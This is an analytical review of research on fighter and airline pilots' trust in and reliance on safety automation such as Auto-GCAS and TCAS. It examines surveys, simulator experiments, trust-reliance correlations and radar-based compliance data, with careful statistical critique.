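In 2014, Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to settle the test pilots' dispute over the chevrons by comparing how low pilots fly with and without them. In an earlier version of the paper, they specified measuring each pilot's change from a baseline flight. That design is better because pilots differ in how low they normally fly, and in small groups, the presence of a few habitually low flyers could be mistaken for an effect of the display.

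The researchers also wanted to measure the pilots' trust in the system, their confidence in flying low, the risk they perceived and their attitudes to safety, to help explain any difference in flying height. For example, pilots with the chevrons might fly lower because they felt safer, or they might feel just as much at risk but fly lower because it helped them win.

The proposal does not give a sample size. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 17 pilots in each group if the difference were one standard deviation, and about 64 in each if it were half that. Koltai and colleagues had managed to recruit 15 test pilots in total. All the pilots in the proposed experiment would have Auto-GCAS, so it could test the effect of the chevrons but not whether having Auto-GCAS makes pilots fly lower.

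No published experiment appears to have compared pilots with and without the chevrons. Lyons and colleagues were still calling for research on them in January 2016.

The closest experiment tested a very different system, and its team included some of the same researchers. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground dispatchers and find new airports for six aircraft at a time. Software recommended an airport for each aircraft. Depending on the scenario, it gave no explanation, the estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, or that estimate and the reasons for it. Each pilot worked through two scenarios of each kind, so the researchers could compare the same pilot's responses across all three.

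The more explanation the software gave, the more the pilots trusted it, the more often they accepted its recommendation, and the less they checked the weather and approach charts. This is causal evidence that showing pilots more about a system can make them rely on it more, as opponents of the chevrons feared.

However, the recommended airport was always the best one available according to the software's calculations, even when the chance of landing there on the first attempt was only 40%. Accepting more recommendations therefore always counted as better performance in the experiment. Sadler and colleagues could not have detected overtrust, because the software never gave the pilots a bad recommendation to reject. The dispute over the chevrons is about overtrust, so this experiment can't settle it.

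### Experiments with combat pilots

Few experiments use fighter pilots, and the recent ones mostly concern drones or autonomous combat aircraft. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes one led by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who had also led the reanalysis of the Auto-GCAS interviews. The experiment tested the "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in all the others around it. Earlier evidence came only from laboratory studies.

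Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each, the pilot supervised four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. One drone made errors in four of the scenarios, and none did in the other two. The pilots found the faulty drone more work to supervise, but its errors did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, but this had no detectable effect.

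The experiment is mildly encouraging for Auto-GCAS because it suggests that pilots can keep one machine's failures separate from another's, and the gossip about Auto-GCAS drew on crashes of aircraft that did not carry it. But these pilots watched the faulty drone themselves, whereas a pilot who hears a rumour about a crash does not see which system failed. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a small pull-down effect. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was "pretty small" and that other researchers needed to replicate the findings.

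*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a University of Iowa experiment on pilots' attention when software flies the aircraft. During live air combat manoeuvres that simulated control by an autonomous agent, participants had to watch the agent and carry out combat tasks other than flying. They did this with and without a new system for guiding their attention, while the researchers measured their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload.

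Better performance at a lower workload is clearly good, but the rise in trust is an improvement only if the participants had trusted the agent too little before. If they already trusted it enough, the rise would bring them closer to misuse.

Researchers can track gaze during a fight, when pilots can't easily stop to fill in a questionnaire. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), an earlier experiment with nine evaluation pilots, examined whether signs of trust could be computed in real time during a dogfight. But any such measure is only a proxy for an attitude, and the link between trust and what people do is weaker than it might seem.

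### How well trust predicts reliance

Ranes and colleagues found that trust did not predict how much 17 Army aviators used automation. The aviators averaged almost 2,200 flying hours. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, they used a joystick and a mouse to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications, all at once. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and saw a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was about 90% reliable in half of the trials and 70% in the other half.

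The aviators answered questions about their general attitude to automation before the trials and about their trust in this automation after each one. The researchers recorded which automation the aviators switched on, whether a prompt came first, and how long they left it running. The aviators' choices depended heavily on the task. Without being prompted, they turned on the automation for managing resources in 59 of the 68 trials, but for communications in only 25. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. They used the 70% automation about as much as the 90% automation, which suggests that their reliance did not closely follow what the system could do.

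Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores, but the aviators did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it worked. If so, a record of how long an aid was on would not show how closely the aviators watched it.

Because the sample was small, the study's failure to find a link between trust and use is only limited evidence that none exists. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant (0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one).

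Pooling many studies helps with this problem. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between people's stated trust in automation and how much they used it or followed its advice. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with an average of 0.15. With a correlation of 0.15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. An experiment would need about 350 people, roughly twenty times as many as Ranes and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

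The average correlation of 0.15 between trust and use is rough. Several of the correlations come from the same participants, and the highest, 0.71, comes from a study of six people. The studies also cover very different tasks, so the true link may be strong in some settings and absent in others. But the true correlation would have to be much higher than 0.15 to justify using a questionnaire in place of a recording. In studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Gaze is therefore a somewhat better sign of trust than use is, though most of the variation in gaze has other causes.

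*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also covers experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as it raised their dependence on the automation. A survey taken after an upgrade to Auto-GCAS could therefore show a large rise in trust even if pilots changed their behaviour much less.

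*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a very different result for people making decisions with help from an AI assistant. Participants rated their trust as they worked, and the researchers compared each rating with what the person did next. The correlation between trust and accepting the assistant's advice was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. People with the highest trust were the most likely to accept bad advice, and those with low trust were the most likely to reject good advice.

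Most of the apparent conflict probably arises because the researchers grouped the decisions by level of trust and correlated the group averages, which removes nearly all the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people accept advice 45% of the time at the lowest of ten levels of trust, rising steadily to 60% at the highest, with a thousand decisions at each level. The correlation between trust and acceptance would be about 0.95 for the ten averages, but only about 0.1 for the ten thousand individual decisions. In this invented example, trust steadily increases reliance, yet knowing how much a person trusts the assistant is little help in predicting what they will do.

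Timing may also matter, because a rating given just before a decision should be more relevant to it than a questionnaire completed afterwards. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested repeated trust ratings during a task in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each commanded four drones against enemy air defences. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a cockpit tablet that blinked if they had not entered a rating for 45 seconds. Scielzo and Lin conclude that these ratings help to diagnose how people respond to the software's recommendations. Participants also wore a wristband to collect physiological data, but the simulator's metal shell caused much of that data to be lost.

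For Auto-GCAS, this means that a squadron's average trust might help predict how the squadron will behave, but an individual pilot's score is of very little use for predicting what that pilot will do. It would be a mistake to use a questionnaire to identify pilots who are likely to switch the system off.

Self-confidence may be one thing the questionnaires don't measure. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in doing the task themselves. Fighter pilots are supposed to be extremely confident, so a pilot could trust Auto-GCAS a great deal and still prefer to do without it. But self-confidence may matter less with Auto-GCAS, because it is on unless the pilot turns it off, whereas Patton's participants had to choose to use the automation.

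### Rare danger, squadron life and the passing of years

Experimenters have to make failures common to have anything to measure in a two-hour session. The drone study put a faulty drone in four of its six scenarios, whereas most squadron pilots will never need Auto-GCAS to save them. A pilot who comes to a laboratory expecting something to go wrong will probably watch the automation more closely than one who has flown hundreds of uneventful missions with it, so such experiments may underestimate complacency.

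Pilots are also in no physical danger in a simulator, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. A pilot who flies too low can start again, so pilots might fly lower in a chevron experiment than they would over real mountains. If this affected both groups equally, the comparison could still show whether the chevrons make pilots fly lower, but it would not reliably show how much lower they would fly in service.

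The predictions about misuse and disuse depend on competition and reputation among pilots, which are absent when a pilot flies alone in a laboratory simulator. If a pilot in such an experiment doesn't fly any lower with Auto-GCAS, it could be because the prediction is wrong or because there were no other pilots to compete with or impress.

Opinions also take longer to settle than an experiment lasts. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of flight tests between 2021 and 2023 to trace how people's trust in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot grew, held steady or declined. It is a case study, which made it possible to follow trust for that long but without the control of an experiment. Because the flights were part of a test campaign, the findings may not apply to pilots in their ordinary work.

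## Surveys and interviews with operational F-16 pilots

Auto-GCAS entered the F-16 fleet in September 2014, according to Lachance. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent out its first survey in April 2015, when squadron pilots had known the system for only a few months. The laboratory planned to continue surveying pilots for four years, long enough to see opinions form and settle.

Researchers also interviewed pilots at their bases. Lachance lists the planned stops as Hill in Utah, Shaw in South Carolina, Eielson in Alaska, Aviano in Italy, Kunsan and Osan in South Korea, and several Air National Guard bases. In the second year the team visited nine F-16 units, four of them outside the continental United States. The F-16 pilots there averaged 836 flying hours. Each interview lasted 20 to 30 minutes, including time for questions about systems not yet in service.

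Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, a set of slides, summarises three years of results:

| Year | Surveys | Interviews | Pilots' trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| Two | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Three | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

Only the first year's findings about Auto-GCAS appear to have been published in journals. The findings from the second and third years are on one slide each, with trust described in words and no scores given. Trust clearly rose, but people outside the team can't calculate by how much. The team does not seem to have published anything from a fourth year.

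It is also unclear whether individual pilots became more trusting or the group being surveyed changed. Lyons puts the number of F-16 pilots in the study at about 500, while the surveys and interviews in the table add up to 721. More than 200 of these responses must have come from pilots who had already taken part, either in the same year or in an earlier one, but Lyons does not separate returning pilots from newcomers. Average trust could have risen without anyone changing their mind if sceptics moved to other jobs and their replacements learned to fly the F-16 with the system already on board. The number of surveys also fell by nearly half over the three years, and pilots who disliked the system may have been the first to stop responding.

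### Who trusted the system in the first year

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, asked the 142 pilots about themselves and their attitudes to the system. Casey Richardson, a co-author, used the same answers in a 2017 dissertation, which gives the total number of pilots as 495, a response rate of 29%. The dissertation gives conflicting dates for the survey. Lachance wrote in May 2015 that the survey had been released the previous month, which is better evidence than a date recalled two years later.

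The date matters because it determines which rescues pilots could have known about. News of the first F-16 saved by the system, over Syria, had come out that February. The rescue of the Arizona student, which later did much to change pilots' minds, did not happen until a year later.

According to Lyons, three things were "uniquely" related to trust in that first survey, meaning that each was still related to trust after the analysis accounted for the other two. They were how well pilots thought the system performed, how much benefit they saw in it, and a trait psychologists call the perfect automation schema, which is a person's general belief about how machines behave. The scale for this trait has two parts. One measures high expectations, with statements such as that automated systems rarely make mistakes. The other measures all-or-none thinking, with statements such as that a system that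 makes an error is broken. F-16 pilots with higher expectations tended to trust the system more, but all-or-none thinking had no detectable relationship with trust.

The link between trust and high expectations of machines is a little worrying. A pilot who trusts Auto-GCAS because machines generally work would trust a worse system just as readily, so that part of the pilot's trust cannot be calibrated to what Auto-GCAS can do.

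Pilots rated Auto-GCAS's performance and benefits in the same questionnaire as their trust in it. A pilot who liked the system for any reason, such as a friend's good opinion of it, might give high ratings on all three. The survey therefore can't show that better performance would increase trust, although it very likely would.

The test pilots whose interviews Lyons and colleagues reanalysed trusted the system partly because they knew its engineers were competent. Squadron pilots did not know those engineers, but this source of trust carried over to them better than seemed likely beforehand. Lyons lists the test community's high standing among the things that helped in the first year, along with a very strong case for why the Air Force needed the system.

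### Was first-year trust calibrated?

The interviews give a more favourable picture of the first year than the survey does. Ho and colleagues asked pilots how their opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard, and whether the system had affected their behaviour. They conclude that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it "appropriately". This seems to confirm the engineers' case study, in which Niedober and colleagues judged that the system's design and testing would promote effective calibration of trust.

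But Lyons reports that pilots in the same year knew little about Auto-GCAS and had a lot of confusion about it. Pilots who don't know what a system can do can't match their trust to its abilities. Moderate trust may well have been about right for a new system with early faults, but if so, that was partly luck. Ho and colleagues' better evidence of well-matched trust is that pilots kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism, and that their trust responded to results, above all to lives saved.

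Pilots also tended to blame the system's faults on hardware, which helps explain how trust survived what Lyons calls "lots of early errors". A pilot who thinks a component failed can leave the fault to the maintenance crew, but one who thinks the software misjudged the terrain has reason to doubt the system on every future flight near the ground. Lyons notes that the errors' effect on pilots depended mainly on the explanation they settled on and the technical information they had.

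Pilots can be right to blame hardware for a failure and still judge the system too leniently. Sound software can't help a pilot who is unconscious in a dive if a failed component has made the system inactive. Pilots should therefore trust the recovery logic more than they trust the system to work on a given day, and a questionnaire that refers only to "Auto-GCAS" could measure either kind of trust.

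Later writers have made the first-year findings sound more favourable than they were. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the longitudinal research as showing that most pilots had no concerns about trust. That would be a fair description of the third year, but trust was moderate at best in the first.

### How trust rose

Lyons writes that the tipping point came in the second year, when the system saved a student and there was a video of it. This was almost certainly the student saved in Arizona in May 2016, whose display recording shows the fall and the recovery. Lyons writes that the save and its video "sealed the deal", and by the third year the recording had become "kind of legendary".

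The video worked because few squadron pilots will ever be in a position to see Auto-GCAS save somebody, and the recording let them watch a save from the student's point of view. But people share such recordings because the pilot survived. The video shows that the system can save an unconscious pilot, but not how often it would fail to. The designers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes, so trust that is "very high and universal" is calibrated only if pilots also keep this in mind. Lyons's slides do not report whether they did.

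The second influence was practice. By the second year, pilots had instructions to use the Pilot Activated Recovery System, the hand-triggered version, during training. They could now feel the aircraft roll upright and pull up by itself, an experience that had previously set test pilots apart. Pilots later used the system on operations as well, and Lyons credits both uses with raising trust in the automatic system. Pilots can learn what a recovery feels like by triggering one themselves, but not when Auto-GCAS would begin one, which is what they had worried about.

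These influences all arrived in the same few years, as did more flying hours, more activations, and the system's inclusion in the pilot curriculum. The study had three yearly readings and no comparison group, so it can't show how much each contributed to pilots' trust. If the video contributed most, another system that takes control from the pilot might gain trust far more slowly without a dramatic rescue to show, even if it worked just as well.

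### Activations that saved nobody

In the first survey, 17 of the 142 pilots had experienced an activation. At about that time, the Air Force had credited the system with saving only one F-16, so nearly all of the 17 must have had an activation that nobody counted as a save. Lyons told Giardina (2016), in *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust*, that the system had saved four pilots by September 2016. A fifth of the pilots surveyed in the second year had experienced an activation, but very few of them can have been among the four he mentioned.

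Most pilots' first-hand experience, then, was of an activation that came too early or interrupted a dangerous descent from which they might have recovered on their own, yet trust still rose. This is better news for the designers than the response to the saves, because anybody would be impressed by a rescue, but pilots won't automatically tolerate a system that takes the controls without obviously saving a life.

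Ho and colleagues also did not expect pilots to say that activations did not harm reputation. This presumably means the reputation of the pilot involved, since an activation suggests to the rest of the squadron that the pilot came too close to the ground. Koltai and colleagues described a culture in which a good pilot does not need help, so one would expect pilots to find an activation embarrassing. It would be useful to know whether the pilots who said this had experienced an activation themselves. About one pilot in ten had, so many of the answers must have been guesses about how other people would react.

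The pilots' tolerance had limits, and Lyons records growing concern in the second year about a new kind of nuisance. By the third year, a fix was on the way, and pilots understood the problem and could predict when it would occur. Predictable nuisances are evidently easier for pilots to tolerate than ones that seem random.

The activation figures also show that most squadron pilots will feel the system act at some point in their careers, although before fielding it was reasonable to assume that most would not. If 34% had experienced an activation by the third year, then about 13% of the pilots who had not yet had one experienced their first each year (0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.66, the share still without one). At that rate, half of all pilots would have experienced one within about five years. The estimate is rough, because pilots who had experienced an activation may have been more likely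 to take part, but activations are clearly far more common than saves.

The first survey, however, came too early to show how an activation affects a pilot's trust. With 17 pilots in one group and 125 in the other, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for an attitude.

### Trust and aggressive flying

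The concern about misuse was that pilots who trusted the system would fly lower or harder because of it. In the first-year survey, the correlation between trust and self-reported aggressive flying was 0.14, which is not statistically significant. This result alone does not show that trust has no effect on misuse.

The confidence interval shows why that would be a mistake. The standard method converts the correlation r into a quantity whose error is easier to calculate:

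z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.14, z is 0.141. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.085 for 142 pilots. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for z of −0.025 to 0.307, which converts back to a correlation of about −0.03 to 0.30.

If both sets of answers are roughly bell-shaped, these values can be compared by dividing the pilots in half by how much they trust the system. At a correlation of −0.03, about 49% of the more trusting half would be more aggressive than the typical pilot, so trust would make practically no difference. At 0.30, the figure would be about 60%, against 40% of the less trusting half. Across a fleet, a difference of that size would matter a good deal for safety. The survey is compatible with both correlations, and its best single estimate is in the direction the researchers feared. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.14 would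 have required about 400 of the 495 pilots.

Even a precise correlation would answer only part of the question, because it compares different pilots, and misuse is a change in how the same pilot flies. If every pilot in the fleet began to fly 100 feet lower after getting Auto-GCAS, the correlation would be zero, because trusting and distrustful pilots would have changed equally. A correlation could also appear without any misuse, since bold pilots might be readier to trust new equipment and might have flown just as boldly before it arrived.

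Repeating the calculation in the third year would have been of limited help, because once nearly everyone's trust is high, trust scores vary little, and this weakens their correlation with other measures. If the spread of trust scores shrank by half, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.16. Misuse could therefore become more common while the survey evidence for it grew weaker.

### The chevrons in strafing runs

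There is more direct evidence that the chevrons changed how pilots fly. In the first year, pilots were very positive about them because they made the system predictable. Ho and colleagues concluded from the interviews that the display could change how pilots fly on operations. They list this as an unanticipated finding, which is slightly odd because the test pilots had argued about this possibility before fielding.

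Lyons reports that by the third year the chevrons, which were meant to announce an automatic recovery, had become part of training and operations for strafing. Pilots were using them as an aid in this low attack, in which they dive at a target on the ground, fire the aircraft's gun and pull out.

Whether this made strafing safer depends on how pilots use the display. An instructor might teach students to pull out as soon as the chevrons appear, which would add a warning to a manoeuvre that has killed people. Or a pilot might learn how far the chevrons can close before the software takes over, and use the extra second to keep firing. The developmental test pilots feared this second use. Both would count as incorporating the chevrons into strafing, and only a record of when pilots pull out could distinguish them.

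It also shows a weakness in defining misuse as any use the designers did not intend. If the Air Force teaches pilots to use the chevrons in an attack, a pilot who does so is following instructions. Any added risk would come from the training, and asking pilots whether they misuse the system would not reveal that risk.

### Why a pilot might not admit to flying lower

Every answer about aggressive flying came from a serving officer who was talking to the Air Force. A pilot who has flown below the permitted height has broken a rule, and even one who stayed within the rules may not want to sound reckless. Lachance names the organisations the laboratory did the study for, including the safety offices of the F-16 programme and of Air Combat Command, the headquarters responsible for much of the fighter force. A promise of confidentiality would help only as far as pilots believed it. The researchers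 also recorded the interviews of pilots who agreed to be recorded.

Pilots could also tell which answers the researchers would welcome. Lachance writes that the researchers were working "to improve trust in and reliance on" such systems. Ho's co-authors, as in the earlier case studies, included an engineer from the unit that tested Auto-GCAS. This doesn't mean that anyone pressed pilots for favourable answers, but it can be hard to tell people who want a system to succeed that you are using it to take more risks.

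This bias could hide the pattern the survey was designed to detect if the pilots who trust the system most are also the most anxious to protect it. They might expect that admitting to misuse would lead the Air Force to remove the chevrons or impose new restrictions. In a hypothetical sample, 30 of 100 pilots with high trust fly lower because of the system, as do 10 of 100 with low trust. The correlation between trust and flying lower is 0.25. If half of the 30 kept quiet and all of the 10 were candid, the survey would record 15 and 10, and the correlation would drop to about 0.08, a large loss for a fairly modest amount of reticence.

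Some pilots may honestly report no change because they haven't noticed one. A pilot's minimum height can fall a few feet at a time, and a pilot who has new equipment, new tactics and another year's experience would struggle to say which of them caused the change.

The bias might be in the opposite direction in some cases. Fighter pilots admire boldness, and they might exaggerate their own in a questionnaire they fill in alone at a computer. They seem less likely to exaggerate to a visiting researcher about a habit that could end their flying careers, though there are no data on how the two pressures balance.

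### Units that flew with the system off

Pilots openly reported that they did not always use Auto-GCAS. In the first year, Lyons found that practice varied between units, and that some flew with the system off. Pilots also turned it off for formation flying and for battle damage checks, in which a pilot flies close to another aircraft to look for damage.

The clearest disuse in the field study is by whole units that fly with the system off. Whoever sets the unit's practice makes that decision, and the pilot's own opinion hardly matters. The early interviews had suggested a different pattern. Koltai and colleagues imagined individual pilots turning the system off because they were too confident to think it necessary. Disuse is also easier to admit when it is the unit's practice, since a pilot who describes it is not confessing to anything. Pilots who are candid about disuse may therefore still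 not be candid about flying low.

Lyons does not give the units' reasons for switching the system off. In formation flying, the reason was probably that a sudden automatic roll is dangerous with another aircraft a few feet away. The designers had foreseen this, and their second principle required the system not to interfere with close formation flying. Units that switched it off either did not know this or did not yet believe it, which fits the confusion that Lyons describes. Switching it off also created the risk that a pilot would forget to turn it back on after the formation.

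Unit practice also makes it harder to infer trust from use. Lyons gave Giardina the example of a car's cruise control: "If you have it and use it, then you obviously trust it." That is reasonable for a driver who chooses whether to turn it on. But if a unit requires Auto-GCAS to be on or off, its F-16 pilots may have to use the system without trusting it, or fly without it when they would prefer to have it on.

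Units flying with the system off do not appear in Lyons's summaries of the second and third years. Those units may all have switched it on by then, which would fit the rise in trust. But the summaries are only about a dozen lines each, so the omission is weak evidence.

### An acceptance model without observed use

Richardson's dissertation examined what leads pilots to accept Auto-GCAS. It applied the technology acceptance model, which researchers developed to explain why office workers take up new computer programs. According to the model's simplest form, people who find a system easy to use tend to think it more useful, and people who think it useful tend to use it.

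*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), the journal version of the analysis, fits this model to the answers of the 142 pilots. The method, structural equation modelling, estimates qualities that can't be measured directly, such as usefulness, each from the answers to a group of related questions, and estimates the links between them. Perceived ease of use had a medium-sized relationship with perceived usefulness, which had a strong relationship with "usage behavior".

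The second result does not show that pilots who value the system use it more, because the questions behind "usage behavior" ask pilots what they believe about the system rather than what they do with it. Nobody checked the answers against the position of a switch or the height of an aircraft. The strong relationship is between two sets of opinions that the same people gave in the same questionnaire, so it is unsurprising. The studies that Patton collected did measure use, and found a much weaker link between it and trust.

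It is also unclear what counts as "using" Auto-GCAS. The model suits a spreadsheet, which does nothing until someone opens it, but Auto-GCAS is normally already on. Ease of use is similarly unclear, since pilots don't have to operate the system on most flights. They may have been rating how easy it was to understand or tolerate, which could explain why ease of use was only moderately linked to usefulness.

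The analysis suggests how to improve pilots' opinion of the system. If their favourable attitudes depend mostly on seeing it as useful, a briefing that explains whom it saves should help more than one about its controls. This is consistent with Lyons's later results, in which the belief that the system was beneficial became universal in the third year and greatly strengthened trust.

### The eight predictions against the pilots' answers

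| Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trust grows with experience | Supported for pilots as a group | Trust rose each year, but Lyons does not follow individuals |
| 2. Pilots accept a system that does not act too early | Supported | Performance was closely tied to trust, and pilots even accepted some nuisance |
| 3. Pilots accept a system that acts without asking | Supported after early reluctance | Trust was moderate at first and very high by the third year |
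| 4. Some pilots fly lower or more aggressively | Untested | The correlation is imprecise and relies on self-report |
| 5. Some pilots think only others need it, and may switch it off | Partly supported | Units switched it off, but not evidently for that reason |
| 6. The chevrons change how pilots fly | Supported | They became part of strafing, with unknown effects on height |
| 7. Younger pilots accept it more readily | Contradicted, though weakly | Novices and experienced pilots trusted it equally |
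| 8. Rumour damages trust | Partly supported | Confusion accompanied low early trust, but stories later raised it |

Squadron pilots at first had reservations about a system that acts without their consent, as one might have expected the test pilots to have. Lyons told Giardina that pilots "initially" did not really like a technology that takes full control of the aircraft, but came to appreciate it once it had saved lives and seldom interfered. The engineers and test pilots who were comfortable with this degree of automation in 2014 were right about where opinion would end up, but their views were a less useful guide to the first year, when a reluctant unit could leave the system off.

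The prediction about rumour was too narrow. In the first year Lyons heard "lots of stories", both good and bad, and pilots were confused enough for the bad ones to do harm. But hearsay later promoted trust in the system more effectively than anything else. The early researchers had noticed that squadron pilots depend on other people's accounts, and this remained true when the accounts improved. One widely shared story of a failure could therefore reduce trust quickly, even among pilots whose own experience of the system had been good.

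The evidence on age comes from a comparison of novice and experienced pilots. According to the summary in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, the two groups did not differ appreciably in trust, but the novices showed more potential for complacency. Experience is only a proxy for age. If the pilots in the first survey were split evenly, each group would have 71, and the comparison could easily miss a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. Interviewees had expected the most resistance from senior officers and administrators, who were older still, no longer flew with a squadron, and would not have been in the sample.

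The finding about complacency deserves more attention than the one about trust. Complacency potential is a person's tendency to stop checking on automation that usually works. A questionnaire can measure this tendency, but it doesn't show whether anyone has acted on it. If novices trust Auto-GCAS no more than experienced pilots do, but would check the ground less carefully because they have the system, a survey of trust alone would miss the pilots most at risk. Novices have also spent the least time judging a safe height without the system's help.

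## Recordings of what pilots and drivers do with safety automation

Pilots may not notice that they have started to fly lower with Auto-GCAS, and those who do notice may not admit it. Recording the aircraft's height avoids both problems. But researchers still have to decide what the recorded behaviour means, and in studies of airline pilots that decision has changed the results by a factor of two or more.

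### What a recording of Auto-GCAS would need to contain

A researcher would need four kinds of data from every flight to measure reliance on Auto-GCAS. The position of the on/off switch would show whether the pilot had turned the system off. The times of activations would give a rate, as long as the researcher also had records of flights without any. The pilot's stick movements would show whether the pilot resisted a recovery, ended it early or had already begun to pull up, as the student in Arizona had. The flight path would show how close the aircraft came to the ground and how it got there.

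Seconds measure closeness to the ground better than height does, as they did in the flight tests, and the useful measure is the number of seconds left before the system would have acted. Auto-GCAS compares its escape path with the terrain throughout the flight, so in principle a recorder could save the smallest margin from each flight, even when the system didn't activate. If pilots were misusing the system, their margins would shrink after they received it.

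The Air Force has told units to report activations, so some records should exist. But a unit that flies with the system off has none to report, and neither does a pilot who comes within two seconds of a recovery on every flight but never triggers one. The published results of the Air Force's field researchers come from surveys and interviews, not aircraft recorders. Airliners offer a much larger public record of how pilots respond to a safety system.

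### How radar records pilots' responses to TCAS

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio units that reply to radar. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first alerts the pilot to help them look for it. If a collision still threatens, it issues a command, officially a "resolution advisory", such as to climb, descend or level off. The pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, except on aircraft equipped to do so automatically. Because TCAS usually leaves the pilot in control, the recordings are evidence about whether pilots act on its commands, not whether they accept losing control.

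Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the system (TCAS) chooses each command on the assumption that the pilot will start to respond within five seconds and then accelerate up or down at a quarter of a g. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one pilot climbs and the other descends. A pilot who does the opposite of the command can cancel out the other pilot's maneuver. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, a Russian crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when the TCAS command was to climb. The other crew obeyed its own TCAS command to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory to look for similar cases around Boston.

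Researchers can study compliance without access to the aircraft. While a command is in force, the transponder sends the command's content to the ground each time a suitable radar sweeps past, every four or five seconds. The radar also records the aircraft's altitude, so researchers can calculate its vertical speed before and after the command.

### How many commands pilots follow

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, published *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), which is based on 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Michalski and Drozdowski examined the 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds and scored the pilots' responses in two ways.

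The strict method follows guidance that IATA, the airlines' trade association, produced with Eurocontrol for airlines that check their own flight data. It checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the command. By this standard, pilots followed 38% of commands, responded too weakly to 24% and too strongly to 5%, and flew in the opposite direction to 34%.

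The method accounts for most of the third of pilots counted as flying the wrong way. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when the pilot receives a command to climb. The pilot takes the five seconds that the designers allow, then accelerates upward at a quarter of a g, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. Three seconds later, the aircraft is climbing at about 450 feet per minute. The pilot has responded as the designers assumed, but the strict method counts the response as a failure because it requires a climb of at least 1,200 feet per minute (1,500 less a tolerance of 300). If the aircraft had been descending at 2,000 feet per minute when the command came, it would still be descending at about 550, and the strict method would count this as an opposite response.

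The lenient method is based on whether the aircraft reached the speed that a prompt pilot could have reached in the same time. By this measure, pilots followed 55% of commands, responded weakly to 31%, made no detectable response to 9%, and did the opposite in only 1%. The remaining responses were excessive.

By either method, pilots followed at most about a third of the commands to climb or descend. These commands require a definite manoeuvre, whereas most of the others only require the pilot to level off. Of the 91 commands to climb that were still in force after 12 seconds, 71 had the same lenient score as at eight seconds, so most of the weak responses were not just slow. TCAS strengthens or reverses a command when the first manoeuvre isn't working, and pilots got more than half of these changed commands wrong, although there were only about 30.

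Other accounts of European data give different figures. Airbus tells crews that pilots fell short of the target in 29.8% of cases and failed to react, overreacted or did the opposite in 11.5%, which leaves nearly 59% correct. This is very close to Michalski and Drozdowski's lenient result for airlines alone, which did better than other operators. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier Eurocontrol study of more than 800 flights, in which about 25% of pilots responded wrongly to a first command and 36% to a follow-up. Michalski and Drozdowski instead found better compliance with follow-up commands (48%, against 38% for first commands, by the strict method), probably because most of their follow-up commands only told pilots to ease off.

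The Boston results depend even more on how obeying is defined. Kuchar and Drumm report that only 13% of responses to climb commands between June 2005 and January 2006 fully met the designers' assumption. Another 63% were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 24% were in the opposite direction. Pilots therefore obeyed 13% of the commands if the slow or gentle responses are excluded, and 76% if they are counted.

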